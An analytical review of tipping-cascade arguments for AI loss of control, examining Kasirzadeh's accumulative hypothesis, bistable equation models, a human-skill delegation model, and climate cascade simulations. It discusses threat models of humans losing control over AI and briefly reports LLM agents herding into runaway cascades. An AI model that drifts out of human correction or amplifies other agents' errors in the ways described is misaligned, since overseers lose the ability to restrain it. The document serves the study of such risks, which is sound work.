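# Objections to tipping-cascade models of AI loss of control

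## What a tipping cascade is and how the idea came to be applied to AI

A tipping cascade is a sequence in which one part of a system tips into a new state and causes other parts to tip after it. Climate scientists use the idea for ice sheets, forests and ocean currents. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect human control over AI to fail in a similar way, with pressure building for years until it crosses a threshold and one failure sets off others that nobody can undo. Three objections are that societies may have no sharp thresholds, that people tend to change course once they see a danger, and that the climate cascades used as the model are less certain than retellings suggest. How serious each objection is depends on what a writer means by a cascade model, and the terms are less precise than they look.

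### The vocabulary

A book pushed slowly over the edge of a table stays put at first and can be slid back. Once its centre of mass passes the edge, it falls under its own weight, even if the pushing stops. A *tipping point* is a value of some pressure beyond which a system's own feedbacks (effects of its state that act back on that state) carry it to a different state. The *control parameter* is the slowly changing pressure that moves the system towards or away from that point, such as the length of the book's overhang or the heat of the hob under a pan of milk about to boil over.

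*Bistability* means having two stable states under the same outside conditions. A light switch, for example, can rest either up or down. *Hysteresis* means that the pressure must fall well below the level that caused a change before the change reverses. On a motorway, a jam forms when the density of cars rises above a certain level, and the density must fall well below that level before the jam clears. Hysteresis makes a change hard to reverse without making it permanent.

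*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) represents a system that can tip as a ball on a hilly landscape. Each valley is a stable state, and the ball rolls back after a small knock. Rising pressure can flatten the valley until the ball rolls away on its own, or a single shock can throw the ball over a hill that is still there. The shallower the valley, the smaller the shock needed. Arguments about AI usually combine the two, with slow erosion making the valley shallow before a shock arrives.

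*Coupling* is how strongly a change in one element affects another. Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate it with a borrowed thought experiment in which someone leans 100 ladders against a wall and ties them together. The ties make each ladder much steadier against small pushes, but a push strong enough to bring one down brings them all down.

In a row of dominoes, each domino is a *tipping element*, a part of a larger system with its own tipping point, and the whole run is a *tipping cascade*. Some sequences only look like one. In a rising gale, a weak tree may fall an hour before a stronger one without touching it. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review of methods and evidence, calls this a "two-phase" cascade and the causal kind a "domino" cascade. An observer who sees only the order of events cannot tell them apart. The difference matters in practice because if the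 gale is what brings the trees down, stopping it after the first falls saves the second.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control here means a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or withdraw the AI systems that shape important outcomes. The literature has no agreed definition. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the proposed definitions and found that they differ on, among other things, whether control can be regained. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, describes AI systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the possibility of recovery open. The Singapore wording makes loss of control irreversible almost by definition, since an episode from which people easily recovered would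 not count.

Stix and colleagues instead grade cases by severity and persistence. Their scale runs from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which is hard and costly to contain, to a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control as soon as a catalyst appears, such as a misaligned goal or a malfunction. Like a cascade model, their account has a slow build-up followed by a trigger. But it does not depend on a tipping point in society, and they propose holding the vulnerable state in suspension indefinitely.

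In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control at one level while keeping it at another. They can also lose it without an AI gaining it, since disruption alone can be enough. A breakdown can therefore count as loss of control even if no rogue AI is involved.

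Several writers expect loss of control to be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a graded scale and concludes that control will most likely be lost gradually. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as two separate risks. Using a graded scale does not settle whether thresholds exist, because a gradual change can still reach one, as when slowly cooled water freezes.

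### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets to AI

The political scientist Morton Grodzins borrowed the phrase "tipping point" from physics in the 1950s to describe a pattern he saw in American cities. Most white families stayed in a neighbourhood while few Black families lived there, but once the number of Black families passed a certain point, the remaining white families left together. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling turned the pattern into a model in which each household has its own limit on how many neighbours of another group it will accept. When one household leaves, the mix shifts, which can push the next household past its limit. In the model, people's reactions to what they see drive the tipping, but whether real neighbourhoods behave this way is an empirical question.

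Climate scientists later applied the language of tipping to the Earth. Lenton and colleagues described the climate's tipping elements in 2008, Scheffer and colleagues wrote about early-warning signals for critical transitions in 2009, and Steffen and colleagues raised the possibility in 2018 that tipping elements could set one another off. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, cites all three papers and applies the same thinking to AI. It offers the most developed version of the cascade argument and is the main target of the objections.

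### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. Discussion of such risks from AI has centred on what Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, in which the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, typically the arrival of a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. In the alternative, the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller AI harms wear down society's resilience over time, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". No single system has to be superintelligent for this to happen. People usually treat these smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical issues.

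Kasirzadeh divides the path to collapse into four steps:

1. A *perturbation* starts the process, for example a software bug or a badly specified model.
2. The disturbance *spreads through a network*, because other systems depend on the faulty one or train on the data it corrupted.
3. *Amplification* sets in as systems build on one another's errors, or as a disturbance loops back and grows with each pass.
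4. A *catastrophic transition* follows. Past a critical threshold, small fluctuations change how the whole network behaves. Kasirzadeh compares this to glass shattering under increasing pressure.

In the accumulative version, many AI systems cause the perturbations, each in its own area of the economy, politics or the military. As the effects accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, and each new disruption becomes more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair. Kasirzadeh's diagram shows this process as a zigzag, with local recoveries along a path of rising fragility. The only explanation given for why these recoveries don't reverse the trend is the shrinking capacity for self-correction, though this is the step that most needs an argument.

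The four steps are not equally well supported. For spread and amplification, Kasirzadeh can point to closely studied examples: trading errors that trigger chains of automated orders, the great blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe, and models of interdependent networks in which one failure overloads other components. For the catastrophic transition, she cites the papers by Lenton and Scheffer, on climate and on critical transitions generally, but gives no worked case of a society or a network of AI systems that crossed such a threshold, so this fourth step relies most on analogy. In a footnote she mentions catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how smooth changes in a parameter can produce sudden jumps, but sets it aside as too technical for the paper, so the hypothesis is stated without equations.

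It illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% hold more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible. Attackers use household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, as entry points, and the world economy has split into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc.

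Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already weakened, and the crash leads to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate on repairs. Once-minor errors in AI systems grow worse in the turmoil and spread into hospitals and communications. Governments turn to their own emergencies instead of responding jointly, and regional conflicts widen into larger wars.

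Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "the tipping point", but in the stricter sense it is a shock that pushes a system past its tipping point. The shock is too large to illustrate the hypothesis well. The hypothesis is that a sufficiently fragile society could fall to a *modest* perturbation, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. To see what the years of erosion contribute, one would need to compare the same blackout in an eroded society and a healthy one, with some reason to think that only the eroded one would fail to recover. The scenario gives a plausible mechanism, in which distrust blocks repair, but doesn't show that this mechanism has a threshold.

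Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without human extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing Covid-19, where a health crisis in one region quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads but poor evidence that it cannot be undone, since travel and trade recovered. The second objection is that the process is too complex to predict, which makes the model useless for managing risk. Kasirzadeh answers that acknowledging complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to tracking critical thresholds, measuring how harms compound and detecting early signs of destabilisation. But this monitoring is only useful if the thresholds exist and there is some warning before they are crossed.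 Kasirzadeh does not address, in either case, the possibility that people would react during the years of build-up.

Kasirzadeh explicitly leaves the location of the thresholds outside the paper's scope, and acknowledges uncertainty about how different feedback loops interact and which signals would warn that stabilising feedbacks are about to fail. Kasirzadeh calls for dynamic models, tested against historical data and controlled experiments, and new methods for calculating how small risks combine. In one footnote, Kasirzadeh also conflates two meanings of "threshold" by proposing to set critical thresholds for AI's social risks through risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating. Regulators can choose a speed limit this way, but a tipping point, if there is one, is a property of the system and does not depend on what experts agree.

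### Who else uses the idea

The wider case for cascades does not depend on AI. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that three trends have made the world more vulnerable to large failures. Connections have multiplied (air passengers doubled from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019), diversity has fallen (food production relies on a few staple grains), and people depend on technical systems that no individual fully understands. They cite Kasirzadeh's suggestion that AI could destabilise economies and societies well before it matches human intelligence. They also caution that a small event can have huge consequences without any tipping point, a caveat that cascade arguments about AI often lack.

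Other papers use parts of this idea. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on AI's environmental risks, describes AI systems as "hyper-connectors" that join previously separate domains, which is a claim that coupling is rising. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) forecasts "a phase transition or tipping point" for existing institutions and value systems. It cites as precedents the 2010 stock-market flash crash, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the pandemic's supply-chain failures and a 1983 Soviet false alarm of nuclear attack. These are fair examples of speed and tight coupling but weaker examples of irreversible change, and in the 1983 case the feared escalation never happened.

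Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, borrow Kasirzadeh's labels "decisive" and "accumulative" but classify tipping points and cascading failures as decisive risks. They keep "accumulative" for slow processes such as the erosion of shared knowledge. The classifications differ because Kasirzadeh's hypothesis has a slow beginning and a fast end, and a reader can classify it by either. Some later uses keep only the slow beginning. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) defines accumulative risk through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's interactions with AI, without mentioning a threshold or collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is about the loss of human influence through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, lists Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of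 Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on the hypothesis to argue that a rival philosophical model of AI risk considers too few mechanisms.

### Four claims and three objections

A full cascade model of AI loss of control makes four claims at once, and each can be true while another is false.

- **A threshold exists.** There is some level of accumulated pressure past which society's own feedbacks do the rest.
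- **The change is abrupt.** It is fast compared with the build-up. A threshold does not guarantee this: a tree dies once someone has cut the bark right round the trunk, but it may keep its leaves for another season.
- **It spreads.** One failure causes the next. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, billions of dollars in trade were lost far from the canal, and nothing had to tip for that to happen.
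- **It cannot be undone.** The flash crash of 2010 was abrupt and self-reinforcing, and as Grey and Segerie note, human intervention restored stability. Things can also go the other way. Arnscheidt and colleagues observe that societies lose older infrastructure and skills as they adopt more complex ones, which is hard to reverse and needs no sudden moment.

The first objection is that societies lack sharp thresholds. Their people and institutions have so many different breaking points that societies change gradually where a simple model would predict a sudden collapse. This objection challenges the claim that a threshold exists. It also weakens the claim that collapse would be abrupt, because without a threshold a sudden collapse needs a sudden cause. It leaves intact the claims that the change would spread and be permanent, and a society could still move gradually into a condition that it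 cannot leave.

The second objection is that people who see or predict a danger change their behaviour, which changes the danger itself. This is called *reflexive adaptation*. People cut the links along which failures spread and repair what broke, so the objection applies to the claims about spread and permanence. It also challenges an unstated assumption behind the four claims, that pressure keeps rising until it crosses the threshold, because people may act before then. Adaptation can also backfire. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when governments respond to a spike in food prices with trade restrictions, they usually push prices higher. Another argument is that AI could weaken *response capacity*, the ability to notice a threat, decide what to do, coordinate and act, so that each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist.

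The third objection is that the climate cascades behind the analogy are less certain than they are presented as being. It applies mainly to spread, because the main doubt is whether one tipping element would tip another, and less to the evidence for thresholds and permanence. An AI cascade could be real even if no ice sheet ever tipped an ocean current, but the case for it would then have to rest on models and evidence about societies.

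## What the equations must assume to produce a cascade

Kasirzadeh states the accumulative hypothesis without equations, so anyone who wants to test its logic has to borrow some. Most researchers who model tipping cascades start from some version of this one:

dx/dt = −x³ + bx + c

Here x is the state of one element, such as a lake or an institution, and dx/dt is how fast that state changes. A value of x near −1 can mean "working" and a value near +1 "failed". The control parameter c is the pressure from outside. The term −x³ pulls x back towards zero, weakly when x is close to zero and strongly when it is far away. When b is positive, the term bx pushes x further from zero. So b measures how strongly the element reinforces its own changes, and its value determines whether the equation has a tipping point.

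### One element, with and without self-reinforcement

With b = 1 and no pressure (c = 0), the element can rest at −1 or at +1. If it starts at −1 and c increases slowly, x rises to about −0.58. When c passes 0.385, the lower resting state disappears and x jumps to about 1.15. When c returns to 0, the element is still failed, resting at +1, and it drops back only when c falls below −0.385. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) gives the exact limits as ±√(4/27). Between these limits the element is bistable, and the distance between them is its hysteresis.

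When b is zero or negative, no part of the equation pushes x away from the middle, and each value of c has exactly one resting state. For b = −1, x is 0 without pressure, rises smoothly to about 0.34 at c = 0.385, and returns to 0 when the pressure is removed. The transition between the two kinds of behaviour is gradual, because the tipping value, 2(b/3)^1.5, shrinks along with b. An element with b = 0.5 tips at c = 0.14, while one with b = 0.1 tips at c = 0.012, and its hysteresis would be hard to notice.

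The equation has a tipping point only if the modeller gives it self-reinforcement, and modellers of cascades routinely do. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) sets b above zero for every element at the outset, as does *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (2025). The software package in *Modelling nonlinear dynamics of interacting tipping elements on complex networks* (2020) has the same bistable element built in, and *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model* (2020) applies it to the climate. This is a sensible way to study how tipping spreads among things that can tip, but it is not evidence that a given institution or society can tip.

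*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes the equation as "just one of many" mathematical structures that produce tipping. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) lists two other routes. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push a bistable system into its other state before the pressure reaches the critical value. In rate-induced tipping, the pressure changes too fast for the system to keep up. Failing to find a critical value of c would therefore not prove a system safe. But someone who proposes one of these other routes for society would also have to show that society has the structure it requires.

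### When one element tips another

Suppose two elements, A and B, are linked, both with b = 1. B is under its own pressure of 0.2, well below 0.385, and A adds d(x + 1)/2, where x is A's state and d is the coupling. While A rests at x = −1, it adds nothing. When A tips, x rises to about 1.15, and A adds about 1.08d.

With a coupling strength of d = 0.1, the total pressure on B rises to about 0.31 and B holds, but with d = 0.2 it rises to about 0.42 and B tips. The threshold is d = 0.17. If B were under no pressure of its own, the coupling would have to be about twice as strong, at 0.36, so a cascade depends as much on B's existing strain as on its link to A. *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?* (2021) varied this existing pressure on the following element and found three different patterns of joint tipping. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*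 (2019) examined negative as well as positive couplings. With d = −0.2, the failure of A would relieve B, reducing the pressure on it from 0.2 to about −0.02.

If the cascade does happen, repairing A does not repair B. If someone forces A back to its working state, the pressure on B falls to a little under 0.2, but B stays failed until its total pressure is below −0.385. This is the strongest support the equations give the cascade argument, because it means that a failure can outlast its cause and that each part must then be repaired separately.

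Krönke and colleagues ran the same kind of test on networks. They forced one element to tip and counted how many others followed. In random networks of 100 elements, no others tipped when the coupling was below about 0.1 on their scale. As coupling rose, either almost no elements tipped or almost all of them did. Clustering, where an element's neighbours also affect one another, made large cascades possible at weaker coupling. These results support the worry about rising connectedness, but every element in these networks had the same tipping value, which probably helps to make the outcome all or nothing.

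### A hundred elements with different tipping values

The objection that societies lack sharp thresholds rests largely on the fact that real institutions differ from one another. If 100 unlinked elements have tipping values spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, the share that has tipped rises steadily with the pressure c, from 25% at c = 0.3 to 50% at c = 0.4 and 100% at c = 0.6. A graph of the total is close to a straight line, with no threshold.

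If the pressure then falls back to zero, none of the elements recovers, because each returns only when the pressure is as far below zero as it was above zero when the element tipped. An element that tipped at 0.2, for example, returns at −0.2. An observer who had watched only the rise could easily have mistaken these 100 elements for 100 that respond smoothly and recover fully. A smooth total therefore does not imply that the process is reversible, and only lowering the pressure would reveal the difference.

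Steep changes can be harmless in the same way. With b = 0, x moves from −0.1 to 0.1 as c goes from −0.001 to 0.001. This would look like a jump on most graphs, but x retraces the same path when c goes back.

Variety in tipping values also protects against sudden collapse only up to a point. In a simple model, each element that tips adds a little to the pressure on all the others, and their small movements before tipping are ignored. Collapse is sudden if the total added pressure exceeds the spread in tipping values, which is 0.4 here (from c = 0.2 to c = 0.6). If the added pressure would total 0.2 once all had tipped, the whole population fails by about c = 0.4 instead of 0.6, faster than before but still gradually. If it would total 0.5, the first element to tip, at c = 0.2, sets off all the rest. An objection based on people and institutions having different breaking points must therefore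 also compare how much they differ with how hard they push on one another.

### A model of human skill and delegation to AI

One of the few attempts to write such equations for AI comes from three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to people's skill when they hand tasks to AI. Their headline result is a critical level of AI capability, about 0.85 of human expert level, beyond which human skill collapses abruptly and for practical purposes irreversibly. The model has two equations:

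dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. In the skill equation, people learn at rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster the more skill they already have, but slow down as they near mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn even after losing all their skill. The last term is forgetting, at rate β. In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K − H) and when others around them delegate, where D̄ is the average level of delegation.

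Self-reinforcement enters this model in two ways. The first is the social term at the end of the delegation equation, which makes people delegate more as others do. Even if people's skill stayed fixed above the AI's, this term alone could let delegation settle at either nothing or everything. The second is the link between the two equations. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) prove that such a link is enough by itself to produce two stable outcomes in a closely related model without a social term. If a learner delegates a fixed share of tasks, skill settles at the same level from any starting point. At the paper's default rate of forgetting, for example, someone who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up at a skill of 0.54. If delegation instead responds to performance, the learner can end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and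 complete delegation, because a learner who falls behind the AI delegates more, practises less and falls further behind. When Huang and Vishnoi let users learn something from the AI's output, skill in the low outcome rises above zero, but the outcome remains. They offer the model as a description of possible behaviour and have not calibrated it.

In *The enrichment paradox*, too, the skill equation cannot tip by itself. When D is fixed at any level below 1, skill has a single resting level. Park and colleagues take one forgetting rate from each of four published studies of skill loss. They then fit the skill equation to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, using each country's internet adoption as D. The fit closely matches 102 results from 15 countries (R² = 0.946), but it leaves out the delegation equation and, with it, both sources of self-reinforcement.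 They therefore fitted only the half of the model that cannot tip.

Park and colleagues say that the evidence "supports the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions". They ask readers to treat the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model until long-term studies have tested it. Readers could easily take their abstract to claim more, because it reports a critical threshold from a model "validated" on school results.

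### Where the 0.85 comes from

The threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps. Park and colleagues ran it 50 times at each of 50 levels of AI capability, K, and averaged the skill left at the end. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95.

Park and colleagues define the threshold as the AI capability at which average skill falls fastest. The curve is steep near 0.85, where the slope reaches 12, so an extra 0.01 of capability lowers average skill by about 0.12. But any falling curve measured at 50 points is steepest somewhere, including the curve of a system that cannot tip. They report that the threshold exists for every set of parameters they tried, moving only between about 0.82 and 0.92, and take this as a sign that it is not a numerical artefact. However, their definition almost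 guarantees that a threshold will exist. An average of 0.594 also reveals little about individuals, since everyone may have lost some skill, or most people may have kept nearly all of theirs while the rest have none.

The equations have a tipping point at K = 1. Below that value, full skill without delegation remains a stable state. The paper's supplement describes a population that starts with a skill of 0.95, delegates 2% of its tasks, and stays near full skill up to K = 1. The simulated people start with a lower skill of about 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks. Park and colleagues attribute the simulated people's earlier fall to random fluctuations that carry them across the boundary between the two outcomes.

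Fluctuations may contribute, but the starting point alone can determine the outcome. With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), AI skill set at K = 0.85 and no randomness, a population that starts with skill of 0.8 and 10% reliance ends in complete delegation. One that starts with skill of 0.95 and 2% reliance ends with full skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, any starting mix of skill and reliance lies exactly on the boundary between these outcomes at some level of AI skill. There is therefore no single critical capability below human level, because the threshold depends on the starting point. The simulations also use a "scope" of 0.7, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, which shifts the threshold but appears in neither equation.

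The model still gives reason for concern. A tipping point at K = 1 means that full skill stops being stable once AI matches the best humans. On the paper's measure, an average over four professional tests with each score capped at 1, GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025. The model also has strong hysteresis, because once everyone delegates everything, that state is stable at every value of K, even zero. Taken literally, this means people would keep using a worthless AI because everyone else does. That result is an artefact of the social term in the delegation equation, but a milder version is easy to believe, such as staff keeping a mediocre tool because the whole office uses it.

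### How long recovery would take

Park and colleagues also argue that recovery would be hopelessly slow even if the AI disappeared. Here their arithmetic is wrong. Without AI, D is zero and the skill equation shrinks to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Integrating from zero gives the time needed to reach a skill of H:

time = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

For half skill, with ε = 0.01, the logarithm is ln 102, or about 4.6, so the time is about 4.6/α. At the baseline α of 0.05, that is 92 time units. Park and colleagues instead give a timescale of 1/(αε), which is 100/α, and state that reaching half skill takes about 2,000 units, more than twenty times too long. The expression 1/(αε) treats the initial learning speed as constant, but in this model learning speeds up as skill grows. The speed has already doubled by the time skill reaches 0.01, and it keeps rising.

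The paper's sensitivity test agrees with the shorter figure. It gives recovery times of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 units for ε = 0.25, which match the formula for a climb to half skill from a start of 0.01. Recovery time also depends only weakly on ε. Increasing ε 25-fold shortens recovery by a factor of 2.8, whereas a timescale of 1/(αε) would shrink by a factor of 25.

The paper's equations also do not support its claim that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. If a society starts at full skill and delegates completely for a period T, it needs at most about (β/α)T to return to half skill. With the baseline rates, that is six years for a decade of delegation. At the much slower rates fitted to the school results (α = 0.013 and β = 0.004), recovery from zero skill would take about 350 time units, which is centuries if the unit is a year,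 but a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of skill.

The skill model has real hysteresis while the AI remains available, but once people stop using the AI, the loss of skill is far less permanent than the model's authors claim. How much less depends on α, which can't be estimated from the four studies of skill loss because they measured how fast people forgot, not how fast they relearned. The equation also assumes that everyone goes back to practising at once, with work to practise on and someone to learn from. Park and colleagues connect ε to training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, and a society that had abandoned those might well recover more slowly than the equation predicts.

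The simulated effects of policy are gradual too. At K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring 40% raised it to 0.528. Outages also raised final skill, from 0.127 to 0.346 when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time. The modellers imposed these conditions from outside. The equations don't include people noticing that their skill is falling and deciding to practise more, so the model leaves out the reaction that the objection from reflexive adaptation depends on.

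### Loops of AI agents

A better-supported case for hysteresis concerns AI systems whose output becomes their own input. van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, models a queue of tasks that a system has to check before a deadline. If the deadline passes, the output goes out unchecked and creates new work, such as corrections or further steps based on a mistake. The total load x, as a share of capacity, then has to satisfy

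x = ℓ + n·x·e^(−(1 − x)θ)

where ℓ is the load arriving from outside, n the average number of new tasks that each unchecked output creates, and θ the deadline measured in average task times. The exponential is the share of outputs that miss the deadline, which grows as the system fills up.

The number n has the same role as b in the cubic equation. When n is below 1/(1 + θ), the system degrades continuously as load rises. Above that threshold, the system collapses suddenly and recovers only at a lower load. If n is 1 or more, reducing the load never restores the system, so the operators have to clear the queue or cut the feedback. Longer deadlines lower the threshold for sudden collapse because they let longer queues build up. With a deadline of eight task times, a sudden collapse is possible once n exceeds 0.11.

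Van Rooyen also tested this on a computer running one program that solved systems of linear equations against real deadlines. With n at 0.5, the system collapsed in eight runs at outside loads between 0.69 and 0.80 of capacity. When van Rooyen lowered the load again, the system recovered only near 0.16, after clearing a backlog that had peaked at about 18,000 tasks. In theory, the recovery point for a steady load is 0.5, so some of the gap between the collapse and recovery loads is lasting hysteresis and the rest is the time needed to clear the queue.

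The experiment is a fair reply to anyone who thinks hysteresis occurs only in lakes and ice sheets. Engineers have documented the same pattern in large computer systems, where a surge of repeated requests continues after its trigger has gone. But the experiment is limited as evidence about AI because, as van Rooyen acknowledges, it ran no AI model and its feedback was "imposed by construction". Van Rooyen programmed it to create half a new task for each missed deadline. It does show that, once the feedback is present, the collapse still occurs with real timing and irregular workloads. Van Rooyen proposes measuring n in working AI systems from their logs, which would be a direct test.

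In the simulations, a single agent running in the bistable range soon collapsed through chance fluctuations alone, while groups that shared their incoming work lasted much longer. The median time to collapse was about 12,000 task times for groups of up to four and 35,000 for eight, and all eight runs with 16 agents were still working after 200,000. Adding agents averages out the fluctuations, so a fleet is less likely to collapse by chance. It also makes the transition sharper, because fewer chance failures occur before the load reaches the critical value, so a system with many parts need not fail gradually. However, averaging does not remove lasting differences between members, which kept the total smooth in the example of the 100 elements.

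### Whether the feedback is there

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can reinforce one another's choices without anyone programming them to. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of language-model agents recommend unfamiliar songs. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had, and others could not. Seeing the counts led to runaway cascades, in which the agents' collective choices grew extreme and unpredictable and drifted away from the songs' own appeal. The agents were generally far more prone to herding than people had been in the original human experiment, and less able to correct themselves. For this setting, researchers have therefore measured the reinforcing term rather than assumed it. But choosing songs by popularity is very different from running a power grid,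 and herding alone does not show that there is a critical level of pressure or that the system would return by a different path from the one it took out.

Reinforcing feedback in one part of a system does not determine how the whole system behaves. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) links five quantities, including human skill, AI model skill and the quality of the online archive that both learn from. Depending on the regime, the same feedback loops produce healthy growth, stagnation, a rebound, oscillations or collapse.

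In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that AI could contribute to an irreversible catastrophe but ask for evidence at each step. They note that failures can cascade in models of interdependent networks, but that applying those models to real infrastructure requires evidence about which services depend on which and what protects them. They also point out that harm can rise steeply without a discontinuous threshold, and that the presence of a feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast anything grows. In their example, a communications failure hampers the emergency response, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. The same crisis could instead bring in engineers and spare equipment that shorten the failure. They therefore hold that analysts have to establish the direction and strength of feedback separately for each system. In the cubic equation,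 that means finding the sign and size of b for each element and of d for each link, which no one has yet done for a society that depends on AI.

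## How well established climate tipping cascades are

Kasirzadeh's case for a catastrophic transition draws on climate research, including the 2018 article by Steffen and colleagues on a possible global cascade. Climate scientists have since simulated such cascades and reviewed the evidence for each link, and they present their results cautiously.

### Four elements and 3.7 million runs

In *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming* (2021), Wunderling, Donges and colleagues simulated the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the ocean currents that carry heat northwards in the Atlantic. Each element follows the cubic equation with b = 1, so the model assumes that all four can tip. The control parameter is global warming, scaled for each element so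 that it reaches the tipping value of 0.385 at that element's critical temperature.

Nobody knows those temperatures precisely, so Wunderling and colleagues drew them at random from published ranges. The ranges were 0.8 to 3.2 °C above pre-industrial levels for Greenland, 0.8 to 5.5 °C for West Antarctica, 3.5 to 6.0 °C for the AMOC and 3.5 to 4.5 °C for the Amazon.

The couplings came from a 2009 survey in which experts estimated how much the tipping of one element would change the odds of another tipping. One of the strongest links runs from Greenland to the AMOC, because meltwater dilutes the salty surface water whose sinking keeps the current going. An equally strong link in the other direction protects Greenland, because a weaker AMOC carries less heat north and so cools it. The direction of the effect was unclear for two of the seven links, so the modellers tried every combination of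 positive, negative and zero. They multiplied all the links by an overall coupling strength, d, which they varied from 0 to 1. They ran the model with 900 sets of values for each combination of 81 temperatures and 51 coupling strengths, about 3.7 million runs in total.

Each run continued until the elements settled, which took roughly 100,000 years of model time. In this model, "tips at 2 °C" therefore means that an element would eventually tip if warming stayed at 2 °C.

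For warming of up to 2 °C, at least one element tipped in 61% of the runs. That figure comes almost entirely from the assumed temperature ranges. If Greenland's critical temperature is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.2 °C, the chance that it lies below 2 °C is 50%. The same reasoning gives 26% for West Antarctica, and a 63% chance that at least one of the two tips without any influence from other elements. Coupling determines how many others follow. The table gives the percentage of runs in which one, two, three or four elements tipped together, for each maximum coupling strength the modellers allowed.

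| Maximum coupling strength | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22 | 21 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 42 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Cascades of two or more elements thus occur in 39% of runs or in 5%, depending on the coupling strength, d, which nobody has measured. A rough calculation shows why most of the range of d produces cascades. At 2 °C, an AMOC with a mid-range critical temperature of 4.75 °C is under a pressure of 0.16. A melted Greenland with a link of average strength adds about 1.2d, enough to tip the AMOC once d exceeds 0.19, if the other links are ignored. About four fifths of the values of d that the modellers tried are above 0.19. Consistent with this, they found that the AMOC's effective critical temperature drops steeply as d rises to 0.2 and then stays about the same.

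They could also have counted false cascades, because they treated any elements that tipped within the same 0.1 °C of warming as a cascade, including unconnected elements with similar thresholds. This matters little here, because chance matches between the two ice sheets would account for only about 1% of runs.

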